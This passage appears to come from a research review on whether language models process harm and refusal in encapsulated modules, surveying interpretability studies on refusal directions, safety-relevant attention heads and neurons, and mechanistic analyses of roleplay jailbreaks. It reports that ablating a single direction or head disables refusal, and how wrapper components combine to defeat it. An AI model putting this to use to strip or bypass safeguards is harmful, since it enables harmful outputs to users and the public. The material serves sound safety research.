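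Attribution patching assumes that L changes linearly, so the researchers checked its results by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with the values those neurons took on the current task's altered prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they didn't. In a demonstration with one model explaining how heat ages a rubber band, ablating language neurons introduced grammatical errors but left the physics correct, while ablating physical-reasoning neurons made the physics wrong but left the grammar intact.

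Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which might have produced the pattern by itself. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters that can do the grammar tasks but fails nearly all the others. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer divisions seem to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

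The evidence is weakest for social tasks, the domain closest to safety, which include judging whether an action is moral or appropriate. Ablating social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. The specialisation is also concentrated in a small minority of neurons. When the researchers kept the top 5% of neurons for each task, the overlap was 14.1% between tasks in the same domain and 10.2% between tasks in different domains.

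### A study that found no subject modules

In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) reached a more negative result with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared four academic subject areas: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They measured the average size of each neuron's activation in each area and calculated each area's share of the total. A neuron that responded equally to all four areas would have a share of 25% in each. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60%, and 99% had no share above about 39%.

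The result was different when they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed the 60% threshold, and ablation had very selective effects. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they zeroed the 2% of neurons that most favoured Chinese. This reduced the probability the model gave to the correct next token of Chinese text by a factor of about 5,000 on average, compared with zeroing the same number of random neurons, but had almost no effect on English.

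Zeroing the neurons most selective for a subject reduced accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points and on the others by 3 to 8 points, again compared with zeroing random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this as general disruption, partly because zeroing the neurons for elementary science reduced accuracy on every subject. Yet a simple probe could identify a question's subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time, so the models represented the subject even though they had no separate neurons for it.

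The choice of tasks may explain much of the disagreement with Han and colleagues. A biology question and a history question both require the model to read English, recall a fact and pick an option, whereas adding two numbers and inferring someone's feelings require different computations. The studies agree on code and mathematics, which both cover. Armstrong and colleagues found that zeroing the neurons that favoured code reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points, and Han and colleagues found that code and arithmetic share neurons.

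The methods also select different neurons. Armstrong and colleagues chose the neurons most active in a subject, while attribution patching chooses those that change the answer. A measure based on activation size would miss a neuron that was equally active in every subject but decisive in only one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based methods might find other neurons. They also ablated 2% of neurons instead of 0.1%, and selectivity falls as the set grows. In one of Han and colleagues' models, ablating the top 0.1% of neurons did 9 times as much damage within a domain as outside it, but ablating the top 5% did only 2.6 times as much. Zeroing the neurons probably doesn't explain the difference, because Han and colleagues saw the same pattern when they zeroed neurons in that model.

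Model size may also matter, since the smallest model in one study is more than three times as large as the largest in the other. Among Armstrong and colleagues' three models, ablating language neurons did more damage in the larger ones, but each model came from a different developer, so size was not the only difference between them. Neither team applied its method to the other's tasks and models, so we can't tell from these two studies which of these differences matters most.

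### What ablation leaves open

Even the clearest result of this kind would not establish encapsulation, because one part of a model can keep working after another part is damaged and still use information from that part when the model is undamaged.

Suppose that a model scores the harm in a request as

$$h = 3r + c$$

where r is 1 if the request is dangerous, and c comes from another part of the model that interprets any story around the request. A researcher tests the model on requests without stories, so c is always 0. Ablating the story part leaves h at 3 for every dangerous request, and ablating the harm part does not affect how the model understands stories. The two parts look entirely separate. But if someone adds a story that makes c equal to −4, the score falls to −1.

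Han and colleagues' tasks resemble the requests without stories. A sum such as 86 + 15 involves no feelings or falling objects, so the neurons for social and physical reasoning are of little use. The small loss from ablating them shows that the model can add without them, but not whether they would affect the answer if the sum appeared in a story about a cheating shopkeeper.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation keeps different computations from interfering while they work on the same text, but they don't claim that the domains are sealed off from one another. In their example, predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics, and all of these must interact with the processing of grammar. They leave to future work the question of how the language system passes its results to the reasoning systems.

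### The fixed-input test

To test whether a part of the model is encapsulated, an experimenter applies the noninterference condition to that part instead of to the final refusal. The experimenter holds the part's proper input fixed, varies everything else, and measures the part's output. If the output changes, the part is not encapsulated.

For a judgement of harm, the natural choice of proper input is the text of the request. The proper input can't be everything that enters a component, because every component would then be encapsulated.

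The experimenter should test surrounding text that bears on the judgement, such as a false explanation of why the request is safe, because a part of the model that ignores irrelevant padding may still respond to a relevant story. The experimenter should also test unrelated text of the same length. If that changes the output just as much, the cause may be the request's new position in the prompt rather than the text's meaning. The experimenter also has to change the proper input and confirm that the output changes, because otherwise a constant output might come from a measurement that detects nothing.

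### Grammar and meaning in BERT and GPT-2

McGee and Blank (2024), in *Evidence Against Syntactic Encapsulation in Large Language Models*, tested whether the models process grammar without influence from meaning. They note that several systems in the human mind seem to be specialised for one domain but open to influence from others.

McGee and Blank studied attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. Some heads link words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its direct object. McGee and Blank reasoned that if a language model had encapsulated grammar anywhere, it would most likely be in these heads.

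They used GPT-2 small and BERT, two early models with 144 heads each. BERT learns to fill in missing words and can attend to later words as well as earlier ones. To find the specialised heads, they ran both models on text annotated with its grammatical structure. BERT's best head for direct objects gave the verb more attention than any other word in 86% of cases. Always choosing the word at the most common distance from the object would have been right in only 40%.

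For each relation, McGee and Blank then wrote 50 pairs of sentences with the same grammar, one plausible and one not. One pair was "The guide showed the visitor a sculpture" and "The guide showed the sculpture a visitor". Attention between the correct words was weaker in the implausible sentences in six of the seven cases tested, all except BERT's head for indirect objects. A head that responded only to grammar would link those words equally strongly in both sentences of a pair.

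In four of the seven cases, attention also shifted towards a lure, a word that would make sense in the role but doesn't fill it grammatically ("sculpture" in the guide example). In both models, when the sentence was implausible, the head for direct objects linked the verb more strongly to the lure than to the real object. Most of the sentences were grammatically unambiguous, so the heads did not need meaning to resolve them.

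One weakness is that plausible combinations of words are also more common in training data. McGee and Blank suggest separating plausibility from frequency with sentences that are plausible but surprising, such as one in which the guide shows the visitor a cyanotype. The distinction matters for encapsulation because, if a head's own weights record which nouns usually go with which verbs, the effect could come from its proprietary database, without any outside information.

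The experiment is also not a strict fixed-input test, because it kept only the grammatical structure the same and changed the word order, or one of the words, along with the meaning. A stricter version would keep the sentence unchanged and vary the text before it, for example by adding a story in which statues come to life and tour an exhibition of people.

Even so, these heads are poor candidates for an encapsulated parser like Fodor's. They are in GPT-2 small, the same model in which Han and colleagues found that language was the only domain with its own neurons. The two studies examined different components, but together they suggest that one model can have specialised language processing that is still sensitive to meaning.

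### Shared and local representations in Claude

A study of much larger models from Anthropic comes closer to the fixed-input test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) starts from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work largely in isolation, and people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read.

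Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude by computing a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding a token's direction to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that token now or later. The J-space is their name for the part of an activation that a small number of these directions can reproduce. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

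Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the J-space for many purposes. When the researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Swaps across a wider range of concepts gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers.

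Other processing did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also have represented the language in some other form that the swap did not change.

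In the experiment closest to a fixed-input test, the researchers showed the model a piece of JavaScript code after either a neutral instruction or an instruction to imagine that the code was Python. They did the same for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each. The instruction to imagine typically raised the J-space activation of the relevant word, such as "python", by several standard deviations. They also trained a probe to detect the property from the rest of the activation, and its reading stayed within about one standard deviation of its normal level in every category. Real examples of the property, such as real Python code, shifted the reading by three to six standard deviations, so the probe was able to respond to the property.

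This resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion because one representation follows what the model has been told while another follows the input. The instruction came before the code, so attention could have carried it to the positions the researchers measured. But an instruction to imagine something gives the model no reason to believe it. A false statement that the file was Python, supported by an argument, would be a harder test. The probe also detects only one linear pattern, and the average shift was small but not zero. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules.

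They also report that after the later stages of training, concerns about safety appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the user's message. If refusals depend on these representations, they depend on a part of the activations that a simple instruction can change. A refusal might be more stable if it depended on a representation of harm outside the J-space.

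## How a model recognises harm and decides to refuse

Researchers need to know how a model refuses a plain request, with no story or argument around it, before they can tell whether context disturbs the refusal. Most of the evidence on this comes from models with public weights, because researchers can read and edit their activations.

### One direction in thirteen models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, the researchers computed the difference of means described earlier at every layer and every template position after the instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such positions would give 160 candidate directions. They tested each candidate on further instructions and kept the one that best removed refusal when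 ablated and best produced it when added, with little effect on the model's other behaviour.

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers ablated a single direction at every layer and position, every model refused far fewer and often wrote harmful content instead. Adding the same direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

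Ablation left most other abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to the topics that models refuse.

With the direction ablated, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80% of a second set of requests, but to only 23% with the developer's standard system prompt. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. So in Llama 2, context could still prevent harmful answers through some mechanism that did not depend on the direction.

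These interventions show what the direction does but not what it represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and checked the result by having a separate safety model judge whether each reply was harmful. *Beyond a Single Direction* found phrase matching less reliable for models that reason before answering.

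### Many directions, similar effects

Later work found that the direction is not unique. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left answers to harmless requests unchanged.

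They then searched for a whole cone of such vectors:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \quad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The basis vectors b are at right angles, and the weights λ cannot all be zero. For example, the cone for the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions in each cone got worse, but more slowly in larger Qwen models.

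Two perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism, because a later layer can compute one from the other. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a direction perpendicular to the original refusal direction also weakened the original direction in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must not change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. They found several directions that nearly passed.

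Ablating one of these independent directions produced more harmful answers than ablating a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together produced even more, and ablating four weakened refusal at least as much as ablating the original direction. Each direction probably carries part of the refusal, since ablating just one should have had little effect if the others were backups. But the search used the same target answers for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of answer.

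Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were refusals for safety reasons, such as refusing to produce hate speech or help with crimes. In others, the model refused because the request was incomplete, needed an ability the model lacked, or treated the model as a person. One kind was the mistaken refusal of harmless requests.

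They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to the directions for incomplete or impossible requests.

Steering largely erased these differences. The test prompts were chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. The other two models behaved similarly, although the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen. The wording of the refusals still varied by direction. One direction made the model point out that it was not human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

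Ablation separated the directions more clearly. In Gemma, ablating the direction for any single kind of refusal reversed at most 14% of the refusals tested, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%. Arditi and colleagues also pooled harmful instructions from several collections, which may help explain why their single direction worked so well.

Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions share using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and other features specific to one or a few kinds. They measured activations just before the reply begins, so this core may reflect how a model commits to refusing rather than how it recognises a reason to refuse.

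### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Models refuse most harmful requests, so separating the recognition of harm from refusal requires cases where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of mistake, along with harmful and harmless requests that the model had handled correctly.

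They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. They chose these positions because Zhao and colleagues had noticed that a model may stop refusing a request when the template tokens after it are removed. The model has already processed the whole request by its last token, so something that matters for refusal seems to happen afterwards.

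At each position, the researchers took the activations for refused harmful requests as one cluster and those for accepted harmless requests as another. They then checked which cluster the mistakes were closer to. As Zhao and colleagues report, the answer depended on the position:

| Request | Closer cluster at the request's last token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | Harmful | Accepted |
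| Harmless, but the model refused it | Harmless | Refused |

The activations tracked whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and how the model behaved at the end of the template. So when the model responded wrongly, it had often still represented the request's harmfulness correctly. This order of events fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that safety concerns appear in Claude while it is still reading the user's message.

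Subtracting the two cluster averages at the request's last token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. It also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained a separate probe for each subcategory of harm and found that a few dimensions captured most of what the probes had learned. Harm may therefore be better described by several related directions than by one.

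Steering along the harmfulness direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so this experiment alone cannot tell the two directions apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a reply-inversion task, in which a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer. After describing what the user wants, the prompt asks whether the request could cause harm and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

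| The user wants to make | Answer without steering | After changing the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model treat the cake as dangerous. Adding the refusal direction did not change the model's correct answer about the cake, but it made the model deny that a bomb could cause harm. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have pushed both answers towards "Certainly". *HARC* (2026) also reports that the two directions are separable, and proposes a way to train them to work together.

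### Declining to answer, or producing the words of refusal

The bomb result raises a problem for the name "refusal direction", since a model that answers "No" to a question has not refused to answer it. A reader made this objection in a comment on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a summary the researchers posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that if steering mostly produces the answer "No", this may undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

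The researchers replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that its effect may be "more shallow" than a true refusal. They suggested that models learn during fine-tuning to use certain words to refuse, and that the direction mostly carries the signal to produce those words. They said that a steered model that isn't instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No" may ignore the question and decline, or may still answer with something like "No". They left open whether models have any general concept of declining to answer.

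Arditi and colleagues' ablations do not necessarily show that the direction controls more than words, even though their models went on to write harmful content instead of refusing in a different way. The first few words of a reply become context for the rest, so if ablation only made "I'm sorry" a less likely opening, a model that began with "Sure" might carry on and answer the request. Similarly, the claim in the yoga reply that yoga is dangerous could be an explanation generated to fit an opening that had already refused.

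The distinction matters for encapsulation. If the decision to refuse is little more than a choice of opening words, anything else that affects those words, such as an instruction to answer in a particular format, can compete with it.

### How much of the network carries refusal

Other researchers have looked for the weights and components that refusal depends on. In early work on Llama 2, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, estimated how much each weight W contributed to a set of refusals:

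$$I(W) = \left| W \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} \right|$$

L is the model's loss on the refusals, which is low when the model gives them a high probability. The score approximates how much this loss would change if the weight were set to zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has a score of 0.1. The researchers calculated the score for each refusal and averaged the results.

Removing the highest-scoring weights stopped the model from refusing, but it also cut average accuracy on six ordinary tasks from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues therefore excluded the weights that also scored highly on ordinary instructions. Removing the remaining high-scoring weights, less than 3% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% while accuracy stayed above 50%.

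They also trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but removing the heads with the most accurate probes disabled refusal less precisely than removing the selected weights. So much of the network seems to contain information about harm, while a smaller part seems to turn it into a refusal.

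Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, found a more extreme case. Disabling one attention head, about 0.006% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna, another early chat model, the share rose from 27% to 55%. The researchers chose the most important head separately for each request, but disabling a head chosen for a whole set of requests also had a large effect.

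Forcing the attention head to attend equally to all earlier tokens did more damage than shrinking its output, so its contribution seems to depend on attending to some tokens more than others. A component that small is easy to locate, but it is hardly encapsulated, because it works by collecting information from elsewhere in the prompt.

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) tried to trace the whole process in six models, from recognising harm to refusing. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by a single word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other, and looked for attention heads that attended more to the harmful word than to its replacement. They call these detection heads. Refusal heads and safety neurons are the components that write most strongly along the refusal direction while the model generates its reply. The neurons cannot read the prompt directly,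 so they can respond to a harmful word only after attention has moved information about it to their position.

Chu and colleagues found that zeroing the detection heads reduced the refusal heads' contribution to refusal more than zeroing the same number of random heads did. Zeroing the safety neurons reduced that contribution even more. This is good evidence that the later components depend on the earlier ones. It is weaker evidence that the detection heads recognise harm, because the word pairs would also pick out heads that only react to alarming words.

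Refusal circuits seem to exist before safety training. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three base models, which had been trained only to predict text but still refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests. In each model, the researchers found a set of less than 1% of the MLP neurons that could produce refusals with all the other MLP neurons switched off, and whose removal made the model comply. When they tested these sets on a new dataset of harmful requests, each model refused every request with only its set of MLP neurons active, and none with only that set removed.

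This test used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything would also have scored 100%. It shows that a small set of neurons can produce refusals, but not that those neurons can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, they also found different circuits, which shared only 26% of their components on average by the overlap measure Han and colleagues used.

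Safety training appears to strengthen a representation of harm that the model already has from pretraining. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an online research report on a model with public training checkpoints, finds that directions from late in pretraining have a modest effect when used to steer the finished chat model, and that directions from any checkpoint after the start of post-training steer it much more effectively.

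Other results count against a separate safety module. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) ablated the 336 attention heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model one at a time and found no small set of heads responsible for refusal. An ablation counted only if it turned refusals into coherent harmful answers without comparable damage to harmless ones, and the study did not test MLPs. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) transplanted weights in two model families and traced refusal mainly to MLPs, especially in layers 8 to 11. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a part of the weight updates from training that affected only safety, and found that the parts with a strong effect on behaviour amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. It also found that harmful and useful prompts activate overlapping regions of activation space. Refusal can therefore depend heavily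 on a few components that also serve other functions.

### Recognition, then decision

These findings suggest two stages. The model first represents whether a request is harmful, and then uses that information, along with other things, to choose between refusing and answering. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, describe the second stage as a threshold:

$$\text{refuse if } \hat{r} \cdot h > \tau$$

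Here h is the activation just before the reply, r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, and τ is the threshold. If τ were 2, an activation that measured 1.5 along the refusal direction would contain some signal of harm, but too little to trigger a refusal.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, but over 70% of those translated into languages with less training data, such as Swahili and Yoruba. Probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, except in the languages with the least data. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the model often represents the harm but does not activate refusal strongly enough. But the probes were trained separately for each language, so they show that the information is present without establishing that the model can use it.

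Encapsulation would mean something different at each stage. Recognition is encapsulated if the representation of harm depends only on the request and the model's weights. Causal masking prevents later text from affecting the activation at the request's last token, but earlier text can still affect it. The choice of token also matters, because if a user adds an argument after the request, an activation read at the message's last token may reflect both.

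The decision to refuse is encapsulated if it depends only on the model's representation of harm and a stored rule for using that representation. If a story distorted the representation, an encapsulated decision would still be based on the distorted version.

A strictly encapsulated decision would also be too narrow for a useful chatbot. Models decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information, as Joad and colleagues' categories show. A wide-scope version could let other text add reasons to decline but never cancel a refusal based on harm. If the model's decisions on Zhao and colleagues' plain requests had followed its earlier representation of harm, it would have refused many harmful requests that it accepted and answered many harmless ones that it refused.

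## What jailbreaks change inside the model

Researchers compare a model's activations with and without a jailbreak, both at the request and just before the reply, to find out whether the jailbreak disrupts the detection of harm or the subsequent decision whether to refuse.

### The same request inside a roleplay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) kept the wording of each request fixed and varied only the text around it. In a roleplay jailbreak, this text gives the model a persona, a scenario and instructions about what to write. The researchers wrote four such texts, each with a different professional setting, and placed harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, inside them. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

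For each harmful request, the researchers also wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both in the same wrapper. A wrapper may contain alarming words, which could raise a reading of harm whatever the request is. The researchers could remove whatever the wrapper added to both readings by subtracting the benign request's reading from the harmful one's.

Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. With a wrapper, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged across the four wrappers. The 41.0% is for Gemma on HarmBench and is probably too low, because the researchers counted most refusals by matching phrases. When an AI judge labelled Gemma's replies to 200 HarmBench requests, the refusal rate was 67.4%.

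Qwen3 refused none of the wrapped requests. Letting it reason before answering only reduced the share of wrapped AdvBench requests that it answered harmfully from 97.4% to 91.6%.

### Measuring the harm contrast

Chowdhury and colleagues computed the difference of means between harmful and benign requests twice, once for plain requests, which gives a reference contrast r, and once for wrapped requests, which gives a second contrast δ. They then calculated how much of the reference contrast survived in the wrapper:

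$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{r \cdot r}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast is as strong along its original direction as it was without the wrapper, and a score of 0 means none of the contrast remains along that direction. The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when they calculate it over the request tokens, and refusal transfer when they calculate it over the assistant-start tokens.

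Suppose that activations have only two numbers. For plain requests the averages are (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for benign ones, so r is (4, 0). Inside the wrapper the averages are (3, 4) and (2, 2), so δ is (1, 2). The score is

$$\rho = \frac{1 \times 4 + 2 \times 0}{4 \times 4 + 0 \times 0} = \frac{4}{16} = 0.25$$

The contrast has kept a quarter of its strength along the original direction. Part of the loss is because the contrast has shrunk, from a length of 4 to about 2.2, and the rest is because it has rotated towards the second number. A probe could still use the second number to separate harmful requests from benign ones, so the score doesn't mean that three quarters of the information about harm has gone.

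The researchers took the requests that a model refused when plain and divided them by whether the wrapper reversed the refusal. Qwen3 has no cases where the refusal survived, so the comparison covers the other three models. These are their average scores on AdvBench in the last quarter of their layers:

| Score | Wrapper reversed the refusal | Refusal survived |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness retention, at the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
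| Refusal transfer, at the assistant-start tokens | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The score at the request was about the same whether or not the model went on to refuse, but the score at the assistant-start tokens was two to three times as high when it refused. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, where the "relay" is the proposed link through which the model's recognition of harm influences its reply. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with a somewhat stronger contrast at the assistant-start tokens (0.17 to 0.25 for reversed refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 for surviving ones).

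Some groups were very small. One wrapper reversed 453 of Llama's refusals on AdvBench and left only 4. But the difference in refusal transfer persisted when the researchers used only wrappers with at least 20 surviving refusals and measured both groups against the same reference contrast.

Most of the loss occurred because the contrast shrank. In the four models, the AdvBench contrast for reversed refusals kept 88% to 99% of its length at the request but only 17% to 29% at the assistant-start tokens.

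### Three reasons for caution about the scores

The low score just before the reply may partly reflect how the model is about to respond. If it is about to answer both the harmful request and its benign partner, it will probably begin the two replies in similar ways, and that alone would make its activations similar. The score could then be low even if information about harm had reached the assistant-start tokens and the model had ignored it.

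Causal masking partly explains the high score at the request. The wrapper's closing instructions come after the request and can't change its activations, but the persona and much of the scenario come before it and can affect them. If this earlier text had no effect, harmfulness retention would be 1. In Llama, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 on AdvBench, depending on the wrapper. Recognition at the request therefore fails a strict test of encapsulation, although most of the contrast survives. The experiment didn't include wrappers made of unrelated text, so some of the loss may come from the request's new position in the prompt rather than the roleplay's meaning.

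For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts also included a standard system message describing the model as a helpful assistant, and the wrapped prompts did not. The missing message may therefore explain part of the fall in refusal in these models. Gemma's chat template has no place for a system message, so its two conditions differed only in the wrapper. Its scores were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant-start tokens when the wrapper reversed a refusal, and 0.26 at the assistant-start tokens when the refusal survived. So the pattern doesn't require a change of system message, though the change may have affected its size in the other models.

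### Editing the activations before the reply

Chowdhury and colleagues edited the activations at the assistant-start tokens to test whether those activations affect refusal. In the repair test, they added the missing part of the contrast, r − δ, to the activations for wrapped harmful requests. In the example above, r − δ would be (3, −2). At the best layer and strength for each wrapper, Llama refused every AdvBench request that it had refused without the wrapper but not with it. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of such requests, and Qwen 2.5 refused 71% to 100%.

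The researchers also ran the opposite test, ablating r in plain harmful requests. The models then stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had refused before. But the strongest results all came from ablation strengths of 2 or more, and any strength above 1 reverses the activation's component along r instead of just removing it.

These results overstate how well the edits would work on new requests, because the researchers computed the directions from the same requests they tested and then reported the best settings. The results for Qwen3 were also much less consistent. At the one strength tried, repair raised its refusal rate on AdvBench by 99.2 points for one wrapper and by 0.2 points for another.

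The repair test shows that these activations can control refusal, but it doesn't show that roleplay works by weakening the contrast. The missing part of the contrast probably contains much of the refusal direction, and adding that direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, as in Arditi and colleagues' yoga example. Also, the edits to Llama worked best in layers 10 to 12 of 32, while the scores come from the last eight layers. By then the model may already have computed whether to refuse, in which case the weak contrast would be a result of that computation.

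### How the parts of a roleplay combine

Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations. In three of the models, adding only the persona to a plain request raised the share of harmful answers by 3.7 points, adding only the scenario raised it by 5.4, and adding only the closing instructions raised it by 12.5. Adding all three raised it by 66 points, from 13.9% to 80.2%, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

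On average across the four models, adding the scenario to a prompt with closing instructions raised the share by 38.4 points, adding closing instructions to a prompt with the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to a prompt with both raised it by 12.4 points. The AI judges marked about 16% of their labels as uncertain. If every uncertain label were resolved against these effects, the two larger ones would fall to 9.9 and 17.9 points, and the persona's effect could become negative.

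Because of these interactions, an experimenter who tested encapsulation by trying each part separately would wrongly conclude that context has almost no effect on refusal.

The researchers then tried to undo the effect of one part of the prompt without changing the prompt itself. They computed the average change that part made to the activations at the assistant-start tokens and subtracted it. For prompts with a scenario and closing instructions but no persona, undoing the scenario's effect lowered the share of harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. It also raised the refusal rate for benign requests in the same wrappers, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma.

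Steering has this side effect because it adds the same vector to every activation, so it can't increase the difference between harmful and benign requests at the edited layer. Suppose the model refuses when its activation measures more than 2 along the refusal direction, and that in a wrapper harmful requests average 1.0 and benign ones 0.8. Adding 1.5 makes the model refuse both. Only an addition between 1.0 and 1.2 would separate them, and individual requests vary too much for such a narrow range to work well.

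*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports the same problem with a different jailbreak, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Adding a harm direction to a small Qwen model's activations restored refusal for 71% to 83% of harmful requests at the best settings, but the model then also refused 40% to 50% of benign ones. A monitor that read the same representation without changing it detected all the harmful prompts under attack and flagged no benign ones, so the model had the information to tell them apart but didn't use it when deciding whether to refuse.

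A more selective edit copies activations separately for each request. In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three attention heads in layer 15, at the assistant-start tokens, with the output those heads gave for the same request without the scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points and changed benign refusals by less than half a point. Copying outputs from prompts with the scenario to prompts without it raised harmful answers by 20.5 points. It isn't clear that the edit preserved good answers to benign requests, because only 14% of Llama's answers to them in this wrapper were useful before the edit.

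This is the most direct evidence of where the story affects the model's computation. The edit changed only what three attention heads contributed at the positions where the reply begins, and left the request's activations unchanged. The researchers suspected that these heads respond to whether the prompt asks the model to act something out or to analyse it. But copying the heads' output between two wordings of the same instruction to analyse also changed the share of harmful answers, by as much as 25 percentage points, so what the heads respond to is still unknown.

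### Persona, rewriting and code

Roleplay leaves the request intact, but many other jailbreaks change it. *HARC* measures how three kinds of successful jailbreak affect the harmfulness and refusal directions. One puts a persona around the request, another rephrases it, and the third disguises it as code.

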